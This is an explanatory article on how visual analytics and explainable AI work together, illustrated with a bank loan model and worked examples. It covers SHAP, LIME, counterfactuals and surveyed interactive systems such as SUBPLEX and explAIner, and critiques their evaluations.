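# How visual analytics and explainable AI work together to understand machine learning models

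## What are explainable AI and visual analytics?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that make the behaviour or outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. In visual analytics (VA), people combine automated analysis with interactive visualization to answer questions about data or a model. The two fields have different origins, but since about the mid-2010s researchers have also built systems that belong to both. In these systems, a person inspects a trained model through interactive charts, some of which show the output of an explanation method.

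A loan-approval model can illustrate the terms of both fields. Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its records of past loans. For each new applicant, the network takes five inputs (yearly income, existing debts, years in current job, number of missed payments and loan amount requested) and returns an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more. One applicant earns €32,000, owes €14,000, has missed two payments and scores 0.41, so the bank refuses the loan. The bank can see every step of the calculation, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. But a network may contain thousands of neurons, and a list of their weights doesn't help a loan officer explain the refusal to the applicant.

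### Kinds of explanation

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli et al., 2023) surveys 67 interactive systems that explain neural networks. It uses "explainability" for any method that helps people understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them. Other researchers distinguish explainability from interpretability, but La Rosa and colleagues found no agreement on how the two differ.

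A post hoc explanation is computed for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. The bank keeps its network and runs a second procedure, which might change the inputs and record how the output changes. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. The bank could replace the network with a scorecard that starts every applicant at 50 points, adds one point per €1,000 of income, subtracts one per €1,000 of debt and ten per missed payment, and approves at 50 or more. The refused applicant gets 50 + 32 − 14 − 20 = 48, and the loan officer can check the sum on paper. Some neural networks fall in between because they include a component that helps explain them, such as a set of prototypes, which are representative cases that the network compares with each new input. La Rosa and colleagues call these networks self-explainable but caution that the added component does not yet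 explain the whole computation.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why this applicant scored 0.41. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, often a whole dataset. The bank's auditors would want a global explanation to understand what drives refusals across last year's applications. A correct local explanation can mislead if it is applied globally, since missed payments may sharply lower this applicant's score but hardly matter for most others.

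Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. One way to compute the score is to perturb the input. If the bank changes the two missed payments to none, runs the network again and gets 0.55 instead of 0.41, then the missed payments lowered this applicant's output by 0.14. Another way is to use the gradient. If f(x) is the network's output for applicant x, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which that output changes when feature i changes slightly, and a large value suggests that the feature is influential. The two methods can rank features differently because the first measures the effect of a large change and the second measures the slope at one point. Feature attribution is the most studied of these families, and its techniques vary the most.

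A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels. Suppose the bank adds another network, which estimates the value of the applicant's house from a photograph. The map would colour each region of the photograph by its contribution to the estimate. A loan officer would find colour on the roof and walls sensible, but would have reason to investigate if the map coloured a car parked outside.

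A counterfactual explanation is a similar input for which the model gives a different output. For the refused applicant, it might be the same person with debts of €9,000, who scores 0.50 and gets the loan. The method looks for an input x′ that makes the distance d(x, x′) as small as possible while f(x′) ≥ 0.50. It can construct x′ by editing the application, or search the bank's files for a similar applicant who got the loan. If d ignores what people can change, the method could return "six more years in the present job", which is accurate but of little use to someone who wants the loan this spring. La Rosa and colleagues single out the use of counterfactuals for what the literature calls recourse, the steps by which a person can reverse an unfavourable decision.

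A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a complex one. For a global surrogate, the bank could train a small decision tree on the network's scores, instead of on the repayment records, and read the tree. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a local surrogate. It generates many slightly altered copies of one application, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model g to the results, so that g approximates f near that applicant. If g is linear, its coefficients serve as feature attributions. LIME can therefore be both a surrogate method, which describes how it produces an explanation, and an attribution method, which describes what the user receives. SHAP, from 2017, also produces attributions, using a formula from game theory. Both methods give the user an approximation, and the coefficients of g explain the network only as far as g imitates it. Researchers use the term "faithfulness"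 for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

Explanation by example uses training cases to explain a model's decision. The bank's system might retrieve the three past borrowers whose internal values in the network nearly match the refused applicant's, and show that two of them defaulted. This leaves more interpretation to the loan officer than a list of scores does, because the officer has to work out what the four people have in common.

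### Visual analytics and its process model

*Illuminating the Path*, a 2005 research agenda from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, contains the definition of visual analytics that later authors keep returning to. In it, James Thomas and Kristin Cook define the field as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) found this too general. In *Visual Analytics*, they wrote that the field "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualizations" so that people can understand, reason and make decisions when the data are very large and complex.

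The added words distinguish VA from ordinary visualization. A bar chart of refusals by income group is a visualization. It becomes part of a VA system when a credit analyst can select the lowest bar, have an algorithm cluster the applicants in it, see the same people highlighted in a second chart of debts and missed payments, and then change the clustering because two of the groups make no sense to her. Charts linked this way are called coordinated views. Computation often has to come before the first chart, too. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 1996 design rule recommends an overview first, then zooming and filtering, then details on demand. With several hundred thousand applications, an overview may be a solid blot. Keim and others amended the rule to begin with "analyse first, show the important".

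In *Visual Knowledge Discovery with Artificial Intelligence*, Kovalerchuk, Datia and colleagues (2022) propose a newer definition, which replaces the interfaces in Thomas and Cook's version with "the direct coupling of learning models and information visualization". This would make machine learning part of the definition of the field. The proposal does not seem to have replaced the older definitions, since La Rosa and colleagues, a year later, quote both Keim's and Thomas and Cook's.

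*Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics*, published by Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues in 2014, describes how a person gets from charts to knowledge. It builds on an earlier scheme by Keim and others with four parts (data, model, visualization and knowledge), and adds the human reasoning that Sacha and colleagues thought the scheme had left vague. The computer's side consists of data, model and visualization, where "model" covers anything from an average to a data mining algorithm. The human side consists of three nested loops.

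The credit analyst might investigate why refusals have risen among the self-employed, using the applications and the network's scores as her data. In the exploration loop, she performs actions and makes findings. An action is a single task that draws a distinct response from the system, such as plotting scores against years in the current job, recolouring the points by type of employment, or computing a new clustering. A finding is an observation that interests her but that she has not yet interpreted, such as a tight column of low scores at zero years. The absence of a pattern she expected also counts as a finding.

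The verification loop involves hypotheses and insights. The analyst gains an insight when she interprets the finding in terms of lending: the people in the column are self-employed and left the field for years in the present job blank, and the bank's software stored the blank as a zero. Her evidence is still thin, so Sacha and colleagues would have her treat the insight as a hypothesis that the network gives these people lower scores because of the false zeros. If she is right, entering the number of years they have run their businesses should raise their scores, so she returns to the exploration loop to test this. The process model accommodates abduction (forming the hypothesis from a surprise), deduction (working out what should follow from it) and induction (gathering evidence for or against it).

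In the knowledge generation loop, the analyst decides whether she trusts the insight enough to accept it as knowledge, which Sacha and colleagues define as "justified belief". Her decision depends on the quality of the evidence and how she obtained it. A statistical test may persuade her more than a pattern she noticed on a screen, and she also has to review how the bank gathered the data. The knowledge she accepts then shapes her next hypotheses. Sacha and colleagues note that real analysis is less orderly, because people follow several hypotheses at once and jump between loops.

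Sacha and colleagues supported the process model descriptively, by comparing it with existing software, most closely with Jigsaw, a VA system for collections of documents. In one of their examples, an analyst supposes that the tone of car reviews will match the numerical ratings, and confirms this in a view that displays the sentiment of each review. Jigsaw supported every type of action in the process model, but it had no built-in way to represent findings or hypotheses, so users had to record them by hand. It is harder to establish whether people's reasoning follows the model's loops, and Sacha and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed evaluation would require a study with expert users.

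In most of VA, a model is a tool for learning about something else, such as documents or borrowers. When the scheme is applied to machine learning, the user studies the model itself, as the credit analyst studies the network. Sacha and colleagues briefly allow for this when they note that an analyst can inspect the weights of a logistic regression to see which features matter most. A saliency map or a list of attributions therefore belongs on the computer's side of the scheme, as one more output to look at. The user still has to notice something in it, interpret it, and find grounds to believe the interpretation.

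### Where the two fields began

Keim, Kohlhammer and colleagues (2010), in *Mastering the Information Age*, trace the ideas behind VA to the statistician John Tukey, whose *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977) urged analysts to interact with data instead of using charts only to present results. They also cite a chip-design system from the early 1990s, in which an experienced engineer watched and steered an optimization algorithm. The name came into use in 2004, and funding began the same year. The US Department of Homeland Security chartered a national VA centre in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and PNNL assembled a panel to write a research agenda. The panel spent about half of its two workshops learning how intelligence analysts and emergency responders work. In Europe, a project funded by the European Commission brought researchers together between 2008 and 2010.

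Some explanation methods are older than the current field. La Rosa and colleagues cite work from 1995 that extracts decision trees from trained networks. XAI took its present shape with a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, started the research in 2017 and closed the programme in 2021.

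The first joint systems date from the same few years. The earliest feature attribution systems in the survey by La Rosa and colleagues are from 2016 and 2017 and lay heatmaps over images or text. An interactive teaching system dates from 2015, but the survey leaves out educational tools. An overview from 2018 covered 18 works on VA for explaining neural networks, and the survey covered 67 five years later. The two used different selection criteria, so the counts give only a rough idea of the growth.

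The founding documents of XAI and VA show their different starting points. DARPA's goal statement, reproduced in HigherGov's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), begins with "a suite of new or modified machine learning techniques" and mentions end users later in the sentence. Keim and colleagues begin with the user, who they say must be the ultimate authority on the direction of the analysis. Given the loan network, an XAI researcher would typically look for an algorithm that takes the network and an application and outputs an explanation. A VA researcher would first ask what the credit analyst has to find out, then choose computations and charts that help answer that question.

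This is a difference of emphasis, since DARPA's programme also considered users. It funded work on explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation, and DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told applicants to assume a user who knows the problem domain but is not an expert in machine learning, and to provide explanations that "enable interaction and drill-down". Still, the two starting points lead to different products. La Rosa and colleagues sorted their 67 systems using five categories of explanation, four of which were already well known in the literature on explaining neural networks. They identified the other, model behaviour, only while analysing VA systems. It covers systems that help people find out how a model reacts in a given situation, such as how the loan network treats everyone who left a field blank.

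## What does each field want an explanation to do?

Several people want an explanation of the bank's loan network, for different reasons. The refused applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair. The credit analyst wants to know if she can rely on the scores for self-employed people, and the engineer who trained the network wants to know why it fails on some of them. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, sort explanations by users like these. They reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, visualization and human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) and identified eight goals and three groups of users, each of which they associate with a research community.

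| Users | Research community | Goals | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI novices, who use AI products but know little about machine learning | HCI | Understand how the system works; judge how far to trust it; notice bias; know which personal data it uses | The applicant |
| Data experts, who use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research | Visual analytics | Inspect a model; tune and select models | The credit analyst |
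| AI experts, who design models and explanation methods | Machine learning | Interpret a model; debug it | The engineer |

Mohseni and colleagues use "explainable AI" for all three rows, but they place LIME and most other explanation algorithms in the last one. XAI, in the narrower sense of research on explanation methods, would therefore serve different users from VA, but the separation is weaker than the table suggests. Model debugging is a goal for AI experts, yet all six systems they list as examples are visual analytics tools. Two of the six also appear in their discussion of tuning, which is a goal for data experts. They note that model designers can use the inspection tools made for data analysts, and that novices and AI experts both look for bias, although they need different tools. They say they separate the groups mainly for "organizational convenience".

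Researchers also disagree about whom VA serves in practice. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) classifies 542 visualization techniques for increasing trust in AI. Of these, 424 target practitioners and domain experts, 204 target AI experts and 113 target developers, with some techniques in more than one group. But *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues, 2022) says that VA research on explanation mostly addresses model developers and neglects domain experts. The two may differ partly because Chatzimparmpas counts a wider range of work. His figures also record whom each technique is meant for, not whether those people used it.

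### Understanding, diagnosis and refinement

VA researchers usually describe their goals as stages of work on a model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish three:

- Understanding: finding out why a model behaves as it does, and why it differs from other models.
- Diagnosis: finding out why training failed to converge (to settle on a stable result) or produced a model that performs badly.
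- Refinement: using this knowledge to make the model more accurate or more robust.

*Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) also uses these stages as the high-level goals of VIS4ML, the visualization research that helps people build, understand or improve machine learning models. It surveys 143 papers and describes the stages as well recognized in the visualization community. Shixia Liu co-wrote both papers, but other groups use the stages too.

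Liu and colleagues give examples of each stage. For understanding, one team plotted images of digits, placing those with similar internal values in a neural network close together. The classes separated more clearly after training, and many of the misclassified images lay among images of another class, such as a 3 that closely resembled a 5. For diagnosis, another team's tool shows which classes a classifier confuses and which features could separate the correct cases from the errors. For refinement, a user of a third tool picked 43 training images by hand, and a classifier trained on them reached 97.43% accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy for 43 randomly chosen images, so it's unclear how much the user's choice contributed.

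The credit analyst's work on the false zeros follows the same stages. Her observation about people with zero years in their current job is part of understanding, and tracing it to the blank fields is diagnosis. The bank can then refine the network by marking those values as missing and retraining it.

An XAI method typically supplies one step of this. Given the network and one self-employed applicant, SHAP might return −0.12 for years in the current job and smaller values for the other four inputs. These values could be correct, but they wouldn't show that the zero stands for a blank, because the network receives only the number. To find that out, the analyst has to compare many applicants and look at how the bank recorded their data.

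In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) express the contrast formally. They call a model with one particular set of weights and parameters a model state. An explanation takes a state as input and leaves it unchanged, while a refinement is a transition function, f: MSₓ → MSᵧ, that turns one state into another. They assign explanations to XAI, for understanding and diagnosis, and transition functions to interactive machine learning, in which people help to train and correct a model. The usual unit of work in XAI is small. Of the 17 earlier explanation methods they compare, 15 give only local explanations, including LIME and several kinds of saliency map. In VA, the unit is closer to a whole investigation, which may end with a different model.

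There are exceptions in both fields. Mohseni and colleagues cite two machine learning researchers who visualized the filters of an image classifier, changed the training settings because of what they saw, and improved its performance. Many VA systems don't support refinement. Spinner and colleagues reviewed a range of tools that help users find a fault but require them to fix it outside the tool.

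The false zeros entered the bank's data before anyone trained a network. Chatzimparmpas argues that most VA research concentrates on the finished model and neglects earlier work such as data processing and feature engineering, the choice and construction of a model's inputs. Of the 542 techniques in his count, 363 deal with a model's output, 156 with the model itself and 120 with its input. Since his 2020 count, the share for output has fallen and the share for input has risen slightly. He also counts 345 papers mainly about neural networks but only 114 mainly about ensembles, which combine many simpler models and often outperform neural networks on tables of data like the bank's.

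Other surveys agree about the gap. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) lists data quality and explainable feature engineering among its six directions for future research. Wang and colleagues add that developers increasingly gain more from better data than from better models. Chatzimparmpas and his co-workers built tools for the early stages, including FeatureEnVi, in which users select, transform and combine features and see how each change affects the model's predictions. These stages also matter for explanation, because an attribution means little to a person who doesn't know what the feature measures or how its missing values were filled in.

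### Fitting explanations to people

Andrienko and colleagues argue that even an explanation with meaningful features may not help anyone understand the model. They describe two mismatches between XAI output and the human mind.

One problem is conceptual. Suppose an XAI method extracts this rule from the loan network: if income is below €35,000, debts are above €10,000 and the applicant has missed a payment, refuse. The loan officer can understand the rule without knowing why those conditions and thresholds should predict default. Andrienko and colleagues take this kind of example from Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, who call such output a "quasi-explanation" because it refers to the data and the algorithm but not to causes known in the domain. The same objection applies to linear models, which most researchers regard as interpretable. A weighted sum of blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature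 has no physical meaning, and neither does the total on the bank's scorecard, although anyone can add it up.

The other mismatch is one of quantity. A person can follow any single branch of a decision tree with hundreds of nodes, but can't take in the whole tree. Andrienko and colleagues tested how far an algorithm could reduce this problem by merging similar rules. They treat each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per feature. Where several nearby boxes lead to the same outcome, the algorithm replaces them with one larger box, which corresponds to a more general rule. The larger box may also enclose some rules with a different outcome. The accuracy of the general rule is therefore

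accuracy = (enclosed rules with the same outcome) / (all enclosed rules),

and the user decides how low it may go. One classifier had 109 rules with 818 conditions. At a minimum accuracy of 0.75 it shrank to 84 rules with 594 conditions, and at 0.6 to 54 rules with 342 conditions.

Andrienko and colleagues concluded that this was still too much to comprehend easily. They blamed the low-level features, which remain after every merger, and thought that higher-level concepts have to come from people. For example, an allergy specialist could group sneezing, a runny nose and a blocked nose as nasal symptoms, and the system could then explain its diagnoses using these groups. They proposed "informed XAI", in which an expert would define such concepts in a VA system and an XAI method would learn to use them. They knew of no existing system that did this.

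Their experiments show that the rule sets shrink only moderately, but don't measure whether people understand the shorter versions better. The accuracy formula is also flawed because it counts rules and ignores how many cases each one covers. For example, a merged rule for refusing loans that encloses three refusal rules and two approval rules has an accuracy of 0.6. If the two approval rules cover 900 of the 1,000 applicants the merged rule applies to, it is wrong about nine in ten of them.

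### Fitting explanations to the model

The main reply from XAI is that an explanation should describe what the model does. If people keep adjusting it to suit the way a loan officer thinks, it may end up describing the loan officer's beliefs about lending. Mohseni and colleagues report a version of this argument by Herman, who warned that people prefer simple explanations. Researchers who rely on human judgement to pick the best explanation may therefore select for persuasiveness instead of transparency. On this view, they should check faithfulness by computation, without asking users.

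An explanation method that leaves out odd details to match loan officers' concepts would hide the false zeros from the people best placed to notice them. The explanation "a short time in the current job lowers the score" matches what the officers already believe, so nobody would question it. A more faithful explanation might be that a value of exactly zero lowers the score sharply, while a value of one year hardly lowers it at all. This is odd, because someone who started a job last week is not much riskier than someone who started last year, and that oddness would lead the analyst to the blank fields.

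In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) try to accommodate both demands. They treat faithfulness and intelligibility (how well the intended user can understand an explanation) as independent properties, and argue that a useful explanation needs a minimum of each. They also say that a faithful explanation which conflicts with human intuition is evidence of a problem in the model. This causes some difficulty, because they make agreement with intuition a prerequisite for intelligibility. Read strictly, this requirement means that an explanation that exposed the false zeros would not be intelligible, and so would not be useful, but the engineer would surely disagree. The requirement makes more sense for a user who has to act on a prediction than for one who is looking for faults.

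Some VA researchers share XAI's concern. Chatzimparmpas warns that data scientists may tune a system until its explanations confirm their own assumptions. He wants systems to show users where an explanation departs from the model. In DeforestVis, one of his tools, users choose how to balance a surrogate model's simplicity against its faithfulness to the original model.

### A disagreement about fishing vessels

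Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026), in *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, continue the argument of 2022. They object that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, or stable and quick to compute, and still be of little use to the person making a decision. They propose showing experts several explanations side by side, so that they can see where the explanations conflict and compare them with their own knowledge. They demonstrate this on a model that is a good test of both positions.

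The model is a random forest that combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. It classifies segments of fishing vessels' tracks as forward movement, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. Its nine features describe speed, the shape of the track and the distance to port, and its accuracy is 0.97. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues extracted the forest's rules and removed redundant and contradictory ones, which left 9,515. These rules describe the model's logic almost completely, but there are too many for anyone to read.

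They then computed feature attributions with three methods. TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values exactly from the structure of the trees, KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values without looking inside the model, and LIME fits a local surrogate. A heatmap for each method shows the attributions for every feature, with the feature's values divided into ten ranges. Squares on the heatmap show how many rules use each range. High speed counted towards forward movement in all three methods and in the rules.

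The explanations differed on curvature, which measures how much a vessel turns. Low curvature counts in favour of forward movement in KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules, but against it in TreeSHAP. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues favoured the majority result because a vessel moving forward on a straight path should have low curvature. They suggested that TreeSHAP may have captured a complex interaction between features that doesn't match the intuitive meaning of curvature.

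If so, TreeSHAP may be the method that describes the forest correctly. Suppose the forest has learned that slow vessels on a straight course are usually heading into port. Low curvature would then lower a slow vessel's score for forward movement, while fast vessels would score high almost regardless of curvature, so on average low curvature would count against forward movement. The explanation "a straight course indicates forward movement" is much easier to understand, and true of ships, but it would leave out the slow vessels that the forest might misclassify. Knowledge of ships can't rule out that possibility, because the question is how the forest uses curvature.

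The majority is also weaker evidence than it looks. KernelSHAP estimates the kind of value that TreeSHAP computes exactly, so if their values have opposite signs, the first check is whether both used the same settings and assumptions. The number of rules that include low curvature doesn't measure how many vessels those rules cover or how strongly curvature affects the result.

The case still supports part of the VA position. A user who had seen only LIME, or only TreeSHAP, would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and the list of 9,515 rules would not have helped. But Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also suggest that users could exclude a method, or give it less weight, if its results systematically conflict with both domain knowledge and the other methods. In this case, users could then remove the only explanation that pointed to unexpected behaviour.

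One could test this directly by taking segments with low curvature, raising the curvature while keeping the other eight features fixed, and running the forest again. If the score for forward movement fell, the majority would be right about those segments, and if it rose, TreeSHAP would be. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues report no such test. It would need care because curvature is related to the other measures of a track's shape, and some of the altered segments would describe routes no vessel could sail.

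## How does an explanation method become part of an interactive system?

A method such as SHAP takes a model and one input and returns a short list of numbers. To build an interactive system around it, developers run it on many inputs, organize the results and display them in charts that people can explore. Some systems also let users change an input, or the model itself, and see what happens.

### From the model to the screen

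Suppose the bank wants such a system for its loan network and last year's 50,000 applications. Its developers first run the network on every application and store the scores, and perhaps also the gradients and activations (the outputs of individual neurons). A hidden layer of 200 neurons produces 10 million activations for these applications, so the developers have to choose what to keep. In explAIner, Spinner and colleagues save summaries of such values during training, because they know in advance which ones the charts will need.

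The developers then compute the explanations with SHAP, which returns five attributions per application, one for each input. The result is a table of 50,000 rows and five columns, the same shape as the bank's data. Where the bank's table has an applicant's income, this one has the effect of that income on the score.

Nobody can read 50,000 rows, so the system groups or projects them. A clustering algorithm such as k-means can put applicants with similar attributions into one group, even if their incomes and debts differ. A projection draws each applicant as a point, with similar applicants as close together as possible. Similarity analysis, which includes projection, is the most common family of advanced analysis in the systems that La Rosa and colleagues surveyed.

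Coordinated views connect these results to something the user recognizes. DRLive, one of the surveyed systems, helps people study a game-playing agent, a model that has learned by trial and error which action to take. DRLive has five linked scatterplots of the agent's inputs, actions and internal values, where each point is one step of a game. When the user selects a cluster of points, it displays the average game screen for those steps.

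The last step is to let the user select, edit and recompute. Selection is fast because it only needs stored results. An edit requires a new output from the model and usually a new explanation, so the interface has to stay connected to the model. explAIner reads stored values when the user inspects one part of a network, but when the user asks for a LIME explanation, it sends the chosen input to a server that runs the model.

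*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) divides the same work among three open-source packages. Zennit computes attributions, CoRelAy analyses them across a dataset, and ViRelAy displays the original data, attributions, clusters and projections together. Researchers had already used the packages on millions of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to look for "Clever Hans" behaviour, in which a model gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

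### What an average can hide

How a system summarizes the table of attributions matters, as a small example with SHAP shows. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output.

Let N be the set of all n features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have in this input and the others vary. The attribution of feature i is

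φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i is added to the features in S. The first bracket weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are added one at a time in random order. The attribution is therefore the average effect of adding feature i over all possible orders.

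Take a model with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let f = 4·x₁·x₂. With two features, the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

With neither feature fixed, f is +4 half of the time and −4 the other half, so v(∅) = 0. If only x₁ is fixed, x₂ still makes the output +4 or −4 with equal chance, so v({1}) = 0. For the same reason, v({2}) = 0. With both fixed, v({1,2}) = 4·x₁·x₂. This gives φ₁ = φ₂ = 2·x₁·x₂.

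| x₁ | x₂ | f | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Each attribution is +2 when the signs agree and −2 when they differ. Over the whole dataset, the signed average for x₁ is 0, which suggests that the feature doesn't matter. The average absolute value is 2, which shows that it does matter but not how. The model g = 2·x₁ + 2·x₂ has the same two averages even though its features don't interact, so a bar chart of either average would look identical for f and g.

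A scatterplot with x₁ on the horizontal axis, its attribution on the vertical axis, and each point coloured by x₂ distinguishes f from g. For f, the points at x₁ = +1 are at +2 if x₂ = +1 and at −2 if x₂ = −1. At x₁ = −1 the colours swap places, which shows the interaction between x₁ and x₂. For g, every point at x₁ = +1 is at +2, whatever its colour.

With more features, the user has to know which pair to plot. A dataset with 37 features has 37 × 36 = 1,332 ways to choose one feature to plot and another for the colour. An exact calculation also needs v for all 2³⁷ subsets, or about 137 billion averages for one input, so without a shortcut like TreeSHAP's, SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

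The features in the example are independent, which avoids one more difficulty. When features are correlated, the user of SHAP has to decide whether the features outside S vary independently of those in S or only in ways consistent with their values. The two choices can give different attributions for the same model. This could be one reason TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP gave different results about curvature in the model of fishing vessels.

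### Groups of explanations in SUBPLEX

An alternative to averaging over everyone is to find groups of inputs that the model treats in similar ways. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *SUBPLEX*, built a VA system for this, after a year of work with a retail finance company on explaining its credit scores. They studied the notebooks (documents that mix code and results) of five data scientists and identified three questions the scientists wanted to answer:

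- Which features does the model use for different groups of customers?
- What does it use once the dominant features are gone?
- Does irrelevant information affect its predictions?

SUBPLEX treats each person's attributions as a vector with one number per feature. It compresses the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most, and then clusters them with k-means. Chan and colleagues tested the compression on 10,000 artificial cases, half of them predictable from feature A and half from feature B. They computed LIME attributions and added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random noise. K-means became slower and much worse at recovering the two halves without PCA, but stayed fast and accurate with it.

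The results appear in two coordinated views. One is a projection of all the attribution vectors, coloured by group. The other lists the features, with each group's average attribution as a bar and a chart of how the values are distributed. A user can draw a loop around some points, compare their average attributions with those of the other points, and make them a new group. SUBPLEX runs inside the notebook, so the user can export the selection and continue in code.

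Applied to f = 4·x₁·x₂, SUBPLEX would find two groups, one with attributions (+2, +2) and the other with (−2, −2), so the group averages would no longer cancel out. But the groups alone wouldn't explain the interaction, because SUBPLEX displays attributions and not feature values. The user would have to export a group and look up the original data to discover that x₁ and x₂ have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other.

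Chan and colleagues demonstrated SUBPLEX on a neural network that accepts or rejects credit applications, using 6,600 applications with 37 features each. An expert first removed a group of applicants whose attributions were all close to zero. The remaining applicants fell into five groups, and the network relied on different information for each, such as recent credit inquiries, the age of the applicant's accounts or a payment 30 days late. In another test, the expert replaced the most influential features with random numbers and retrained the network. No feature then had a significant attribution for two-thirds of the applicants, while the network relied on a clean payment record for the rest.

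In the third test, the expert added meaningless random features to the data and retrained the network. Groups with clear attributions were hardly affected, but groups without a clear pattern had higher attributions on the random features. The expert concluded that the network was less reliable for unusual applicants and warned against using it for niche decisions. This casts doubt on the first test, in which the expert had removed similar applicants as noise. It would be safer to set such a group aside and examine it separately.

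SUBPLEX projects the attributions in a way that makes groups easier to see, but the gaps on the screen are wider than the real differences between the attributions. It first places a few points from each group and uses them as anchors for the rest. It then increases the pull of anchors from a point's own group by 30% and shrinks the distances between anchors in the same group by 30%. K-means also returns as many groups as the user asks for, so a clear gap in this plot is not evidence that the groups are real.

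Five data scientists tried SUBPLEX in one-hour interviews, and most were sceptical of the projection. One asked what the space meant, and some first asked where the axes were. They still used the projection to find outliers, and they agreed that inspecting every feature would be too laborious. When they noticed high attributions on features that the developers had scrambled, they suggested that the cause might be overfitting, a leak in the data or a fault in the explanation method. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing groups helps people generate hypotheses. They didn't compare SUBPLEX with ordinary charts or measure whether the hypotheses were correct.

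### The explAIner framework

SUBPLEX covers one kind of explanation and leaves changes to the model to the user's own code. Spinner and colleagues designed explAIner to support the whole process, from understanding a model to improving it. It is built from modules called explainers, which take one or more model states as input and return either an explanation or a change to the model. Spinner and colleagues classify explainers by how much data they cover, whether they treat the model as a whole or examine its parts, and what they depend on (the data, the model or domain knowledge).

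A chain of five explainers illustrates the framework. The first visualizes a model. The second suggests a change, which produces a new model state. The third compares the old state with the new one, the fourth uses both states to propose another version, and the fifth writes a report. Eight further mechanisms support the process. Some monitor the model, for example by tracking its accuracy or checking whether new data differ from the training data. Others help the user with guidance or a record of earlier steps.

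Spinner and colleagues implemented part of this as an extension of TensorBoard, a widely used tool for inspecting neural networks. The user can apply LIME, saliency maps and other methods to a network and save the results as cards in a bar that stays on the screen. In one example, a network misclassifies a handwritten 7. The user applies two attribution methods, and explAIner suggests adding convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image. After the change, the network recognizes the 7 and both methods highlight relevant parts of it.

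Improving a model with explAIner is less automatic than the framework implies, because the system displays its suggestions as text and the user has to change and retrain the network elsewhere. The suggestions come from general rules about the network's structure and task, as well as from what the user has found. Convolutional layers, for example, help with most image tasks, so a developer might well have added them without seeing any attributions.

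Nine people tested explAIner: two novices, two people who used machine learning in their work and five developers. Each spent about an hour with a member of the research team, thinking aloud while they analysed networks for handwritten digits. Most found the division into understanding, diagnosis and refinement sensible, although many would have merged the first two. Everyone liked the saved cards and would have used them to communicate results. Half thought the system was too complex for beginners.

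The participants' main doubts were about the explanations and the suggested improvements. Some participants, mostly developers and novices, didn't trust the output of the explanation methods. Others doubted that a system could offer competent improvements at the click of a button. To address the distrust, Spinner and colleagues proposed "meta-explanations", such as displaying the surrogate model that LIME has fitted. This would help users who want to know where the numbers come from, but it could also make people more confident in an unfaithful explanation unless the display shows how well the surrogate fits.

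The study gives useful feedback on the design but doesn't establish that explAIner helps people understand or improve models. It had no comparison group, and a researcher was present to explain the system and guide participants who got stuck.

### A survey of 67 systems

La Rosa and colleagues surveyed how developers combine the two fields. They searched publication databases, collected papers from three earlier surveys and went through ten years of the main journals and conferences. They found 196 papers and narrowed them down to 67. Each paper had to describe a VA system that let users interact with the data or the model, explained what a deep neural network had learned or why it produced an output, and had been tested on such a network. The survey excludes teaching tools, static charts and systems that only track performance.

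La Rosa and colleagues had at least two team members read each paper and record 38 characteristics, such as the type of data, the intended users and the charts. They put the full classification online in a searchable browser. Many systems belong to more than one of the five categories of explanation.

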